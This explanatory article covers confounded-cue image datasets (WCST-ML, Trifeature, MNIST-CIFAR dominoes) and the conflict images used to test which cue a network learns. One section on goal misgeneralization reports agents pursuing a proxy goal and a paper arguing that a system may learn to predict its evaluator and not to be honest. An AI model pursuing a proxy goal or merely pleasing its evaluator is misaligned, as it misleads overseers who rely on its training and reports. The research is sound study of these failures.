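# Training images with perfectly confounded features: how to build them, test on conflicting cues and read the result

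## What a perfectly confounded training set is and what it can show

A perfectly confounded training set is a collection of labelled images in which two or more properties, such as colour and shape, each predict the label without exception. Machine-learning researchers build such sets to find out which property a neural network learns to use when any one would be enough. They cannot tell this from training accuracy, because a network can reach 100% using any of the properties. They therefore test the trained network on images in which the properties predict different labels, and check which property its answers match.

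A neural network classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and outputs one class from a fixed list, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The training set is a collection of images with correct labels. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those labels. Researchers then evaluate the network on the test set, a separate collection that is not used in training.

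Much of the material comes from three public collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The version of ImageNet used in most vision research has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### A grid of three colours and three shapes

Crossing three colours with three shapes gives a grid of nine kinds of image. The experimenter assigns class 1 to red and to the circle, class 2 to green and to the triangle, and class 3 to blue and to the square. The training set contains only red circles, green triangles and blue squares, which are the diagonal cells of the grid. The six off-diagonal cells stay out of training.

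| | Circle | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | training image, class 1 | colour rule 1, shape rule 2 | colour rule 1, shape rule 3 |
| **Green** | colour rule 2, shape rule 1 | training image, class 2 | colour rule 2, shape rule 3 |
| **Blue** | colour rule 3, shape rule 1 | colour rule 3, shape rule 2 | training image, class 3 |

A network can label every training image correctly by learning only "red is 1, green is 2, blue is 3" or only "circle is 1, triangle is 2, square is 3". The training algorithm changes the weights in response to mismatches between outputs and labels. Neither rule produces any mismatches, so the labels don't favor one rule over the other.

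Fresh test images do not help if they come from the same three cells. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with stars and moons in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A classifier could therefore use shape, location or the number of white pixels, and all three rules worked equally well on test images with the same layout. Their network did well on those images but fell to chance accuracy when location no longer indicated the class.

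For a blue triangle, the colour rule gives 3 and the shape rule gives 2, so a single answer from the network trained on the grid separates the two rules. That answer does not establish that the network follows either rule for every combination of colour and shape. Each of the six off-diagonal cells can receive any of three answers, so 3⁶ = 729 complete rules agree with the training data. Only one of these is the pure colour rule, and one is the pure shape rule. Another uses colour for blue objects and shape for everything else, and an experimenter who tested only blue triangles would mistake a network following it for one that always uses colour.

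The network might also answer 1 for the blue triangle, which fits neither rule but may not be a random error. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the example in which size also predicts the class. Given a small blue triangle, a network that classifies by size answers 1, one that classifies by shape answers 2, and one that classifies by colour answers 3. The size network's answers would look like noise to an experimenter who had not noticed that all the class 1 objects were small.

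Scimeca and colleagues also give a short proof of why the design works. Every setting of the weights that solves the colour task on the whole grid also solves the diagonal, and the same holds for the shape task. No setting solves both tasks on the whole grid, because the network would have to give both 3 and 2 as the answer for the blue triangle. The pure colour networks and the pure shape networks are therefore two separate groups among the networks with perfect training accuracy. The proof does not show which group training will reach, so the experiment tests this.

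### Terms

A *feature* is a property of the image that the experimenter varies, such as colour, shape or the digit in the top half of a picture. A feature is a *cue* if it predicts the class in the training set. In the grid, colour and shape are cues. If the experimenter scatters the objects at random, their position is a feature but not a cue. Cues are *perfectly confounded* when they agree on every training image, so that each alone predicts every label. A *conflict image* is a test image whose cues point to different classes.

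*Predictivity* is how often a feature alone gives the correct label in the training set. Under perfect confounding it is 100% for every cue, but researchers can also set it lower. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images with ten possible shapes and ten possible colours. They varied the probability that the colour matched the shape from 0.1, where the two are unrelated, to 1, where they are perfectly confounded. At 0.5, if red were the colour matched to triangles, half of the triangles would be red and the rest would be other colours.

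*Reliance* is how much a network's answers depend on a given feature. Conflict images measure reliance, which is different from the information the network encodes. A network that always answers by colour may still encode shape in its internal activations.

The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Two runs that differ only in the seed can still produce models that use different rules, because more than one rule fits the training labels.

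### Controlled training and ready-made networks

Readers often mix up two experiments that use similar test images. In a controlled-training experiment, the experimenter builds the confounded training set, trains a network on it and then tests it with conflict images. In a ready-made-network experiment, the experimenter takes a network already trained on natural photographs, usually ImageNet, and shows it conflict images without further training. The best-known images used in this second kind of experiment combine one object's outline with another's surface texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ImageNet networks tended to classify these images by texture, although *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that conclusion.

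A network's preference for one feature supports different conclusions in controlled-training and ImageNet experiments. If colour and shape predicted the labels equally well in a controlled-training experiment and the network answers by colour, predictivity cannot explain the result. The cause must be how easily the network could extract each feature, its architecture and training procedure, or a confound that the experimenter overlooked. If an ImageNet network answers by texture, another possible cause is that texture predicted the labels better in the photographs. Hermann and Lampinen distinguish the experiments on this basis, because the statistics that connect features and labels are unknown and uncontrolled in ImageNet, whereas the experimenter sets them in a synthetic dataset.

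Coloured shapes on a plain background are easier to control than photographs but differ greatly from them, so a preference for colour among the shapes may not carry over to photographs. Researchers who want to know how an existing vision model behaves still have to test that model. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), for example, compares models on both the older conflict images and a new benchmark.

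Some experiments train only part of a network on confounded images. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses both controlled training and what it calls frozen-probe audits. In an audit, the experimenter keeps an existing encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers) fixed and trains only a small classifier on top of it with confounded images. The result shows how easily a classifier can learn the shortcut from that encoder's output. Unlike a controlled-training result, it is not evidence of how the encoder itself developed, because the experimenter did not observe the encoder's training.

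### Rats, pigeons and sorting cards

Psychologists ran into this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, whose odour was unintentionally confounded with its colour, and the colour discrimination disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. Comparative psychologists call this *unintended cue learning*. The anecdote rests on a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

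Other animal researchers confounded cues deliberately. Lea, Pothos and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination*, trace the practice to studies of the 1960s in which several visual dimensions each predicted food perfectly. They note that some birds seemed to respond to only one dimension. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at one of two compounds, a white triangle on red or a white circle on green. They then showed red, green, the triangle and the circle separately, and each bird pecked almost only at the colour that had been paired with food. Wilkie and Masson said only that one might take this to mean that the birds had ignored form.

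However, learners don't always rely on a single cue. Lea and colleagues trained pigeons on circles in which hue and diameter were both fully valid cues, then tested them on combinations from parts of the range not used in training, the counterpart of off-diagonal images. All of the pigeons used both cues. After a second experiment, they concluded that cue use depends largely on how salient the differences are on each dimension. An experimenter who makes the colours vivid and the shapes nearly alike therefore partly determines which cue the learner will use.

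The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg developed for people, has cards that correspond to both the diagonal and the conflict image. *Long-Term Cognitive Outcomes of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a clinical paper that used the test, lists its four key cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. Colour, shape and number change together from card to card, as on the diagonal of a grid. The person matches further cards to these four. A card with three red stars, the example in *Cognitive network reconstruction in individuals who use opioids*, matches the triangle by colour, the stars by shape and the crosses by number. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong", without revealing the rule, and changes the rule after ten correct answers in a row. The test therefore measures how readily a person gives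 up a rule. Scimeca and colleagues named their image design, WCST-ML, after this test. They kept the ambiguous card but dropped the feedback, so their version measures which rule a network has adopted.

### The same ambiguity in goals

AI safety researchers care about this because goals can be confounded just as cues can. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, training cannot separate them, and the system may learn to pursue either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the far right, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization* and argue that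 it may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the same reasoning to honesty. A system that learns from an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. Confounded images are the simplest controlled form of the problem, with two cues that the experimenter can name and a network that takes little compute to retrain. A classifier of coloured shapes takes no actions and pursues no goals, but its training data likewise do not determine what it does when the two cues conflict.

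Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the counterpart of the grid for goals. A level of a game is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true one, and distinguishing if at least one is not. They prove that an approximately optimal agent can still pursue the proxy when distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, since the reward it loses there is too small to matter. This shows only that the failure is possible, and in practice a few exceptions can do much to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. So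 a few stray off-diagonal images in a supposedly confounded training set could change the result.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment much like the colour and shape grid. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

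Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that result with more than 1,000 agents and found the contrast less clear than it looked. Shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half of the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades. With both problems fixed, they tested 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green, as if they preferred shape. This is probably because yellow on a screen is red plus green, and each agent had learned to find its target mainly through one of those two colour channels. An agent that used the green channel would head for a green line because of its colour. On plain black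 backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for about half of the variation in its apparent choice between colour and shape (R² = 0.56). Testing a single agent with one pair of objects could therefore have shown a preference for either colour or shape, depending on the seed and the objects used.

### The steps of the experiment

A controlled-training experiment on images guards against these mistakes at different stages. The order matters because fixing a fault in the training images after the networks have been trained means training them again.

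1. Choose the images and the features that will serve as cues, with the same number of values for each, and assign every value to a class.
2. Set the difficulty of each feature, for instance by how far apart the colours are or how much the shapes differ, and check it by training on each feature alone.
3. Look for leftover confounds: size, brightness, position, a single colour channel, or anything else that happens to follow the class. Inspect the images at the resolution that the network receives.
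4. Train on the diagonal images only, and confirm that the network has learned them.
5. Test on conflict images from all the off-diagonal cells, and keep anything that is not under study the same as in training.
6. Score each answer by the cue it matches, and count separately the answers that match none.
7. Repeat the whole run with new seeds, and report how the networks vary as well as their average.

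## Building objects that vary in colour, shape and texture

Drawn objects suit these experiments because the experimenter can give any shape any colour and any surface texture. Trifeature and WCST-ML are two image sets of this kind, and researchers have trained networks on both with perfectly confounded cues. With Trifeature they then measured which features the network encoded, and with WCST-ML which cue its answers followed.

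### The Trifeature recipe

Hermann and Lampinen built Trifeature from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, which combine in 1,000 ways. The images can be rebuilt in four steps:

1. Draw the shape inside a square of 128 by 128 pixels, and rotate the square by a random angle between −45 and 45 degrees.
2. Put it at a random position in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, keeping the whole shape inside the frame.
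3. Fill the shape with the texture, which gets a random rotation of its own, and apply the colour. Use textures that differ visibly within a patch of 10 by 10 pixels.
4. Make 100 versions of every combination, for a total of 100,000 images.

Position and rotation vary at random, so neither is a cue. The 10-pixel limit makes texture a local property. A network usually has to combine information from a much larger area to recognise the shape.

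In the full pool of 100,000 images, the three features are independent. To correlate shape with colour, Hermann and Lampinen matched each shape to one colour at random, then drew training sets of 4,900 images. In each set, an object had the colour matched to its shape with a chosen probability between 0.1 and 1. Otherwise, it was equally likely to have any of the remaining colours.

The steps between 0.1 and 1 are less even than they look. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* gives a formula for the information, in bits, that a cue carries about the label when there are K equally common classes and the cue matches the label with probability p:

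I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p) / (K − 1)]

For ten classes, this comes to 0 bits at p = 0.1, 0.74 bits at 0.5, 2.54 bits at 0.9 and 3.32 bits at 1. At a matching probability of 0.5, the cue carries less than a quarter of the information it carries under perfect confounding.

Hermann and Lampinen trained on seven of the ten values of each feature and held back the other three for the validation images, which are used to check a network during training. Each validation image had a held-back value for at least one feature other than the one the network had to name. When shape and colour were perfectly correlated, only texture could take a held-back value, because every familiar shape kept its usual colour.

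### Colour over shape, and shape over texture

Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet, an early design with eight layers, and ResNet-50, which has fifty. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. In one condition, shape and colour each predicted every label, and texture was irrelevant. In the other, texture and colour swapped roles.

They then measured the *decodability* of each feature, which is how accurately a simple classifier can predict it from the network's internal activations. They froze the trained network, recorded its activations for a set of images, and trained a one-layer classifier, called a decoder, to predict the shape, colour or texture from them. They trained the decoders on images in which the features were uncorrelated, because with correlated images a shape decoder could have scored 100% by using colour instead.

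One cue was always much more decodable than the other. In AlexNet trained on shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape considerably less so. When it was trained on shape and texture, shape was much more decodable than texture. ResNet-50 gave the same order in both conditions. Hermann and Lampinen did not confound colour with texture, so the ranking of colour above texture is inferred from the other two pairs.

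The order matched the one in untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Decoders could already read all three features from the upper layers of these networks with accuracy well above chance (14.3% with seven classes). Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. Decoders read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNet. That colour is easy to decode after training is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use it.

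The fall in the other cue is more informative. In AlexNet trained on shape and colour, shape was less decodable than in the untrained network at two of the layers examined, although it predicted every label. Texture decodability fell below its untrained level at the last convolutional layer when the network could use shape. In networks trained on a single cue, the decodability of irrelevant features also fell below its untrained level but stayed above chance. Training on a perfectly confounded pair can thus make a predictive cue less decodable, much as training on a single cue does to irrelevant features.

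Hermann and Lampinen also tried pairs in which one feature predicted every label and the second matched it with a probability from 0.1 to 0.9. They expected the second feature to become more decodable as the correlation rose. In AlexNet, its decodability exceeded the untrained level only at 0.9, and only slightly. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that the second feature gains most of its information about the label near the top of the range. However, the second feature was also redundant at every setting, because the first already gave the label.

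These results concern what the networks represented and do not show how they resolved a conflict between the two cues, because the validation images kept the cues correlated, as in training. Hermann and Lampinen note that uncorrelated validation images would also have been reasonable, but they wanted to match the many real datasets in which training and validation images come from the same source. The decoders received activations for objects whose colour and shape disagreed, but the experiment did not score the network's own answers to those objects. A network that encodes colour well and shape poorly will probably answer by colour, but this has to be tested.

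### WCST-ML

Scimeca and colleagues used WCST-ML, a procedure that turns any collection of images with labelled features into a confounded training set and matching test sets. The experimenter chooses which features will serve as cues and sets the number of classes, L, to the smallest number of values that any cue has. The experimenter then drops surplus values from the other cues and divides continuous ones, such as age, into L intervals with equal numbers of images. Features not chosen as cues vary at random. The training set consists of the diagonal cells of the grid of cue values, where every cue corresponds to the same class.

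Giving each feature the same number of values keeps the comparison fair. If each class had one shape but two colours, a network would need to learn twice as many associations to classify by colour. Some cues can still be easier to learn than others. For example, an experimenter who reduces six sizes to three can keep sizes that are far apart or nearly alike, which affects how easily the network can use size.

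Scimeca and colleagues' first source was DSprites, a collection of simple drawn symbols. It contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions, which makes 737,280 images. They added four colours, which made 2,949,120 images of 64 by 64 pixels. They also had to repair the orientation labels, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and so identical pictures had different labels. Without the repair, orientation would have been partly unlearnable, and a network's failure to use it would have looked like a preference for the other cues.

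With colour, size, shape and orientation as cues and three values for each, the grid has 81 cells, but only three appear in training. The second source, UTKFace, has 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Gender has two labels, so each cue is limited to two values (L = 2), and two of the grid's eight cells appear in training. One class might contain only younger women from one ethnic group, and the other class only older men from a different group.

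Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different initial weights: a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They then counted how many answers over the whole grid matched each cue.

On DSprites, all three networks relied most on colour, and nearly 100% of their answers matched it. The feed-forward network's and transformer's answers matched each of the other cues about 33.3% of the time. A network that used only colour would match them at exactly this rate, because its answer would agree with any other cue in one cell out of three. ResNet20 relied less exclusively on colour and also used size, shape and orientation, in that order. The order of size and shape is less certain, because another measure in the same paper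 reverses it.

On the faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No cue dominated as colour had, and the three together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy on the diagonal. Scimeca and colleagues compare the reliance on ethnicity with the reliance on colour in DSprites and conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. That is plausible, but the experiment did not separate skin colour from other differences between the groups' faces.

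Scimeca and colleagues then stopped the dominant cue from predicting the class. Colour, for example, still appeared in the pictures but varied at random. Size became the leading cue for DSprites, and gender for the faces, while the remaining cues kept their order. The networks could learn to use size, but had made little or no use of it while colour predicted the class. An experimenter who sees a network ignore a cue should run this check before concluding that the network cannot extract it. Scimeca and colleagues relate the order of the cues to estimates of how complex each one is.

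WCST-ML and Trifeature both rank colour above shape. Their results for other cues are hard to compare, because Trifeature does not use size or orientation as a cue and the DSprites images in WCST-ML have no textures.

### Later uses of the two sets

Researchers soon used WCST-ML to test remedies for shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trains and tests ensembles (groups of networks trained for the same task) on WCST-ML images. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) applies WCST-ML to two image collections, coloured DSprites and UTKFace. Each collection has one training set in which the features are fully correlated, and a separate test set for each feature.

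Trifeature is used differently in multimodal learning, the study of models that combine several kinds of input, such as pictures and text. Two Trifeature images stand in for two kinds of input. In *SynCo*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) use a procedure from an earlier method called CoMM. They train an encoder without labels, then freeze it and train a linear classifier on its output, much as Hermann and Lampinen trained their decoders.

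The procedure uses two training sets. In one, the paired images have the same shape but independent textures. The classifier has to name the shared shape, a test of *redundancy*, and the texture of the first image, a test of *uniqueness*. In the other set, a fixed rule matches each of the ten textures with one of the ten colours, and the second image always has the colour matched to the first image's texture. The classifier has to decide whether a new pair obeys the rule. This tests *synergy*, which Dai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *HRIL*, define as information that emerges only from the inputs together.

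Synergy has been the hardest of the three. In Yarici and AlRegib's comparison, a method that only pulls matching images together scored 100% on the shared shape, 11.6% on texture (chance is 10%) and 50% on synergy (also chance). CoMM scored 71.6% on synergy, and their own method scored 77.58%. *InfMasking* (2025) reports a gain of 5.6 percentage points over CoMM from hiding parts of the input during training. Another paper of the same name, *InfMasking* (2026), reports 77.0% for InfMasking and 71.4% for CoMM. When Yarici and AlRegib ran both methods themselves, the gap was about 4.5 points.

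*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same tests for another method that trains without labels. *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) also uses them, adds a separate test for the texture of the second image, and finds that methods trained with labels generally do better.

These studies keep Trifeature's control over correlations but measure something different. A high shape score means that a classifier can read the shape from the encoder. It doesn't show which class the model would choose if shape and texture pointed to different classes. The texture score of 11.6% still resembles Hermann and Lampinen's result in that training again left little trace of a feature it did not reward.

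### People and networks on the same images

A network's choice of cue might reflect only which cue stands out in the pictures. If so, people should make the same choice. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested this in *Feature blindness* by teaching people and networks the same five categories of invented object. Each object was made of 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, arranged in four short segments and one long one. The arrangement of the segments defined the object's shape, and each category had a different shape.

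A second feature also predicted the category: a patch of a particular colour at a particular location in Experiment 1, the colour of one segment in Experiment 2, the average size of the patches in Experiment 3, and the colour of the whole figure in Experiment 4. In the first version of each experiment, shape and the second feature both predicted every label. In the second version, the second feature still predicted every label, but only 80% of the training images had a diagnostic shape.

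Malhotra and colleagues tested with four kinds of new image. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the shape, except on the non-shape images, where it had to match the other cue.

| Test image | What it contains | Learner uses shape | Learner uses the other cue | Learner uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | the two cues, paired as in training | high | high | high |
| Conflict | the shape of one category and the other cue of another | high | low | medium |
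| Shape | the shape alone | high | low | high |
| Non-shape | the other cue, with the segments scattered | low | high | high |

Single-cue images make the conflict result easier to interpret. A learner could reach medium accuracy on conflict images because it has learned both cues or because it has learned neither well. Only a learner that has learned both would do well on both kinds of single-cue image.

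Twenty-five people took part in each version of each experiment. They saw 300 training images for one second each, guessed each one's category and learned whether they were right. After every 60 training images, they took a 40-image test without feedback. The main network was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Malhotra and colleagues trained it further on 2,000 images and ran it with ten seeds. AlexNet, VGG-16 and a network trained from scratch gave the same pattern.

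When both cues were perfect, people chose shape in the first three experiments, and their accuracy on non-shape images was between 20% and 24%, where chance is 20%. The network favoured the non-shape cue in all four experiments. It did well on non-shape images, and on conflict images its answers matched the shape no more often than chance. Its accuracy on shape images was above chance in the first three experiments, so it had learned something about shape. It learned nothing measurable about shape in the fourth, where it could use the colour of the whole figure. This agrees with the preference for colour in Trifeature and WCST-ML.

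The fourth experiment also shows how an average can mislead. On average, the 25 people seemed to use both shape and colour, with middling accuracy on every test except the one with both cues intact. But 12 of them relied mainly on shape and 13 mainly on colour, so hardly anyone used the strategy that the average suggested.

Making shape less reliable led the network to use it even less and rely almost entirely on the other cue in all four experiments. In the first three, people continued to use shape and stayed at chance on the more reliable cue. In the fourth, 7 of 25 people relied on shape, compared with 12 in the first version, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

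Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 first trained on a version of ImageNet that encourages the use of shape. The network relied on shape more than before when the cues were equally predictive, but it still relied more on the other cue when that cue was more reliable, even when they froze every layer except the last.

In the first two experiments, people used shape because they could not learn the other cue in the time available, not because they preferred shape to another usable cue. Conflict images alone would not have revealed this, but Malhotra and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed the diagnostic shape and left a single cue, with ten people for each cue. Accuracy was 98.67% for the colour of the whole figure and 52.40% for patch size, but 21.47% for the colour of one segment and 17.47% for the single patch, both at chance. The network learned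 all four cues. People still failed on the segment and the patch when the experimenters told them which feature to use and showed each image for three seconds.

Poor eyesight or small screens are unlikely explanations, because people in a pilot study could point to a patch's location to within about a quarter of its width. Malhotra and colleagues suspect memory load, because a learner must remember the colours of five segments and compare them across images. The amount of practice also differed, as the network trained until it stopped improving, while people had 300 trials in the main experiments. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch to patch size with much more training.

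They also calculated what a learner with no prior preferences would do if it used all the evidence in the training images. In Experiments 2 to 4 this ideal learner was evenly split on conflict images, as the design intended. In Experiment 1 it favoured the patch over the shape, because a patch at one diagnostic location is evidence for its category and the blank background at the other diagnostic locations is evidence against the other categories. Two cues that both predict every training label can therefore provide unequal evidence on a conflict image.

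*Understanding feature use divergences between human and machine vision*, a Stanford thesis, compared people with networks, showing people the images only briefly to make the conditions more similar. People still favoured shape over texture, but texture influenced them more than earlier work had reported.

### When texture beats shape

More recent results reverse the order of shape and texture that the Trifeature results suggested. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* describes networks trained on four shapes and four textures, where shape was the correct label and texture was a highly reliable predictor of it. A small convolutional network classified 87.9% of conflict images by texture and 5.6% by shape, while a small vision transformer classified 93.7% by texture and 3.8% by shape.

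The same happened with perfectly confounded cues on less artificial images. The experimenters laid a different texture over each class of CIFAR-10 photographs and trained two convolutional networks from scratch. Both networks classified every conflict image by its texture rather than by the object in the photograph.

These results do not directly contradict Hermann and Lampinen, who measured decodability, not answers to conflict images. The features also differ despite sharing names. The shape in Trifeature is a single drawn outline, and its textures were harder to decode than its shapes before any training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the counterpart of shape is whatever distinguishes a deer from a horse in a small photograph, which is much harder to extract than a triangle. The overlay, the counterpart of texture, repeats one pattern for each class. The "shape before texture" result therefore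 applies to particular drawings, and an experimenter who draws new ones has to establish the order again.

The order also depends on how strongly the features are confounded. Another experiment used handwritten digits drawn with textured strokes, and simple classifiers trained on the output of ten fixed encoders. When the texture matched the digit in 75% of training images, the classifiers named the correct digit on 38.3% of conflict images and followed the texture on 31.3%. When it matched in every training image, the figures were 0.5% and 97.5%.

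Earlier training can change the order too, but the change may not last. After first training with random textures, the small convolutional network answered by shape on 81.2% of conflict images with the four shapes and four textures. On CIFAR-10, networks first trained with textures unrelated to the class followed the object on 30.5% of conflict images and the texture on 6.8%. After one pass through images with a highly predictive texture, they followed the object on 4.7% and the texture on 82.7%, and after 48 passes they followed the texture every time.

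## Joining MNIST digits to CIFAR photographs

In a drawn object, colour, shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so changing one usually disturbs the others. For example, scattering the parts of a figure to destroy its shape also moves its colours. Concatenated images, often called dominoes, keep each cue in its own part of the picture. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built the best-known set, MNIST-CIFAR, by joining handwritten digits to photographs.

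### The MNIST-CIFAR recipe

The images can be rebuilt in four steps:

1. Choose two digits and two kinds of photograph. In the main version, the digit 0 goes with automobiles and the digit 1 goes with trucks.
2. Add a black border to each digit, which enlarges it from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32. Copy its single grey channel into all three colour channels, so that it has the same dimensions as a CIFAR photograph.
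3. Place the digit above the photograph. The joined image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide.
4. Make 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

The digit and the photograph occupy separate halves of the image, so the experimenter can make a conflict image by replacing one of them. In an image of a digit 1 above an automobile, both halves are ordinary and only their combination is new to the network. If the network's prediction changes when only the digit is replaced, an altered photograph cannot be the reason.

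CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs of each kind, so if the set's classes are equal in size, each photograph appears about five times. Each digit image appears about four times. The set therefore has far fewer independent examples of either cue than it has images.

The digit is also always on top, so a preference for the digit cannot be distinguished from a preference for the upper half of the image. Position is an unlikely explanation for a convolutional network's preference, but an experimenter can rule it out with a second set of images in which the photograph is on top.

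### Four networks that answered by the digit

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on the joined images: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen test image, and kept the label of the unchanged half. They report the results as the area under a curve (AUC), where 1 means the network's scores separate the two classes perfectly and 0.5 is chance.

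Replacing the photographs left the AUC at 1.00 for all four networks. Their output scores hardly changed, so a contradictory photograph did not make the networks less confident. Replacing the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53. The networks' answers therefore contained almost no information about whether the photograph showed an automobile or a truck.

GoogLeNet could learn the photographs, reaching 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it to tell the same automobiles from the same trucks without any digits. But the photographs and digits were equal only in how well they predicted the training labels. Every truck and every digit 1 in the training set had the truck label, yet the network trained only on photographs still misclassified about one new photograph in twenty.

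The choice of classes made little difference. Shah and colleagues paired the digits 1 and 4 with automobiles and trucks in a second version, and 0 and 1 with airplanes and ships in a third. Across all three versions, the AUC with random digits was between 0.50 and 0.54. The model might have used the photograph slightly, but the excess over chance is too small to support any conclusion.

Shah and colleagues also searched for a single small pattern that, when added to any image, would make DenseNet121 misclassify it. The search could change pixels anywhere in the image, but 99.3% of the resulting pattern's budget went to the digit. This agrees with the replacement test, and it didn't require showing the network any unfamiliar combination of halves.

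They also asked whether adversarial training would make networks use the photograph. This method trains a network on images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. A network that used both halves should be harder to fool, because the attacker would have to alter both. Before adversarial training, the three networks in this experiment classified at most 0.1% of attacked images correctly. Afterwards, the networks classified 98% to 99% correctly but still relied only on the digit.

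This result has two weaknesses. First, the published table gives accuracies near 50% for images with random photographs, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. The text and the other tables contradict this, so the label should probably read "random digits". Second, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is enough to ruin a photograph, but a white digit on black remains legible. The training may therefore also have pushed the networks away from using the photograph.

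Shah and colleagues tested ensembles only on artificial numerical data, not on the joined images. When the data had several equally simple features, different networks learned different ones, and averaging their answers improved accuracy. When one feature was simpler but less reliable than the others, every network used it. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because their members made the same mistakes. Averaging should not help on MNIST-CIFAR either, since the networks all classify by the digit.

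### Other dominoes, and models trained to disagree

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the easy top half, a digit 0 or 1, and varied the harder lower half across three datasets. The lower half was a digit 7 or 9 in MNIST-MNIST, a coat or a dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or a truck in MNIST-CIFAR. The clothes come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures. Because the easy cue is the same in all three datasets, an experimenter can see how the result depends on the difficulty of the other cue.

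Kirichenko and colleagues also tested their networks with the top half of the image blacked out, but they note that this test can be misleading. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black square looks more like a 1. A network that still relied on the top half might therefore answer "1" for every such image. Because the black square can itself act as a misleading cue, there is reason to replace a half rather than black it out.

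The same observation applies to Shah and colleagues' results, since a network could partly separate 0 from 1 by the brightness of the upper half without recognising either digit. All three of their versions include 1, the thinnest digit. The results therefore show only that the network uses something in the top half, not that it recognises the digit.

Dominoes have become a common test for methods that train several models to disagree, such as D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues, and DivDis, by Lee and colleagues. These methods aim to produce one model that uses the digit and another that uses the photograph, so that a person can choose between them. Every model that fits the labels gives the same answers on perfectly confounded training images, so the methods need other images, on which the cues conflict, to make the models disagree. These images don't need labels.

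Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, objects that these methods rely on information about the test images, which a developer may not have in advance. An experimenter testing a method on dominoes can simply make the conflict images, but such images are likely to be unavailable elsewhere. A success on dominoes shows that a model can learn the photograph with the help of unlabelled conflict images, but not that it would do so from the confounded set alone.

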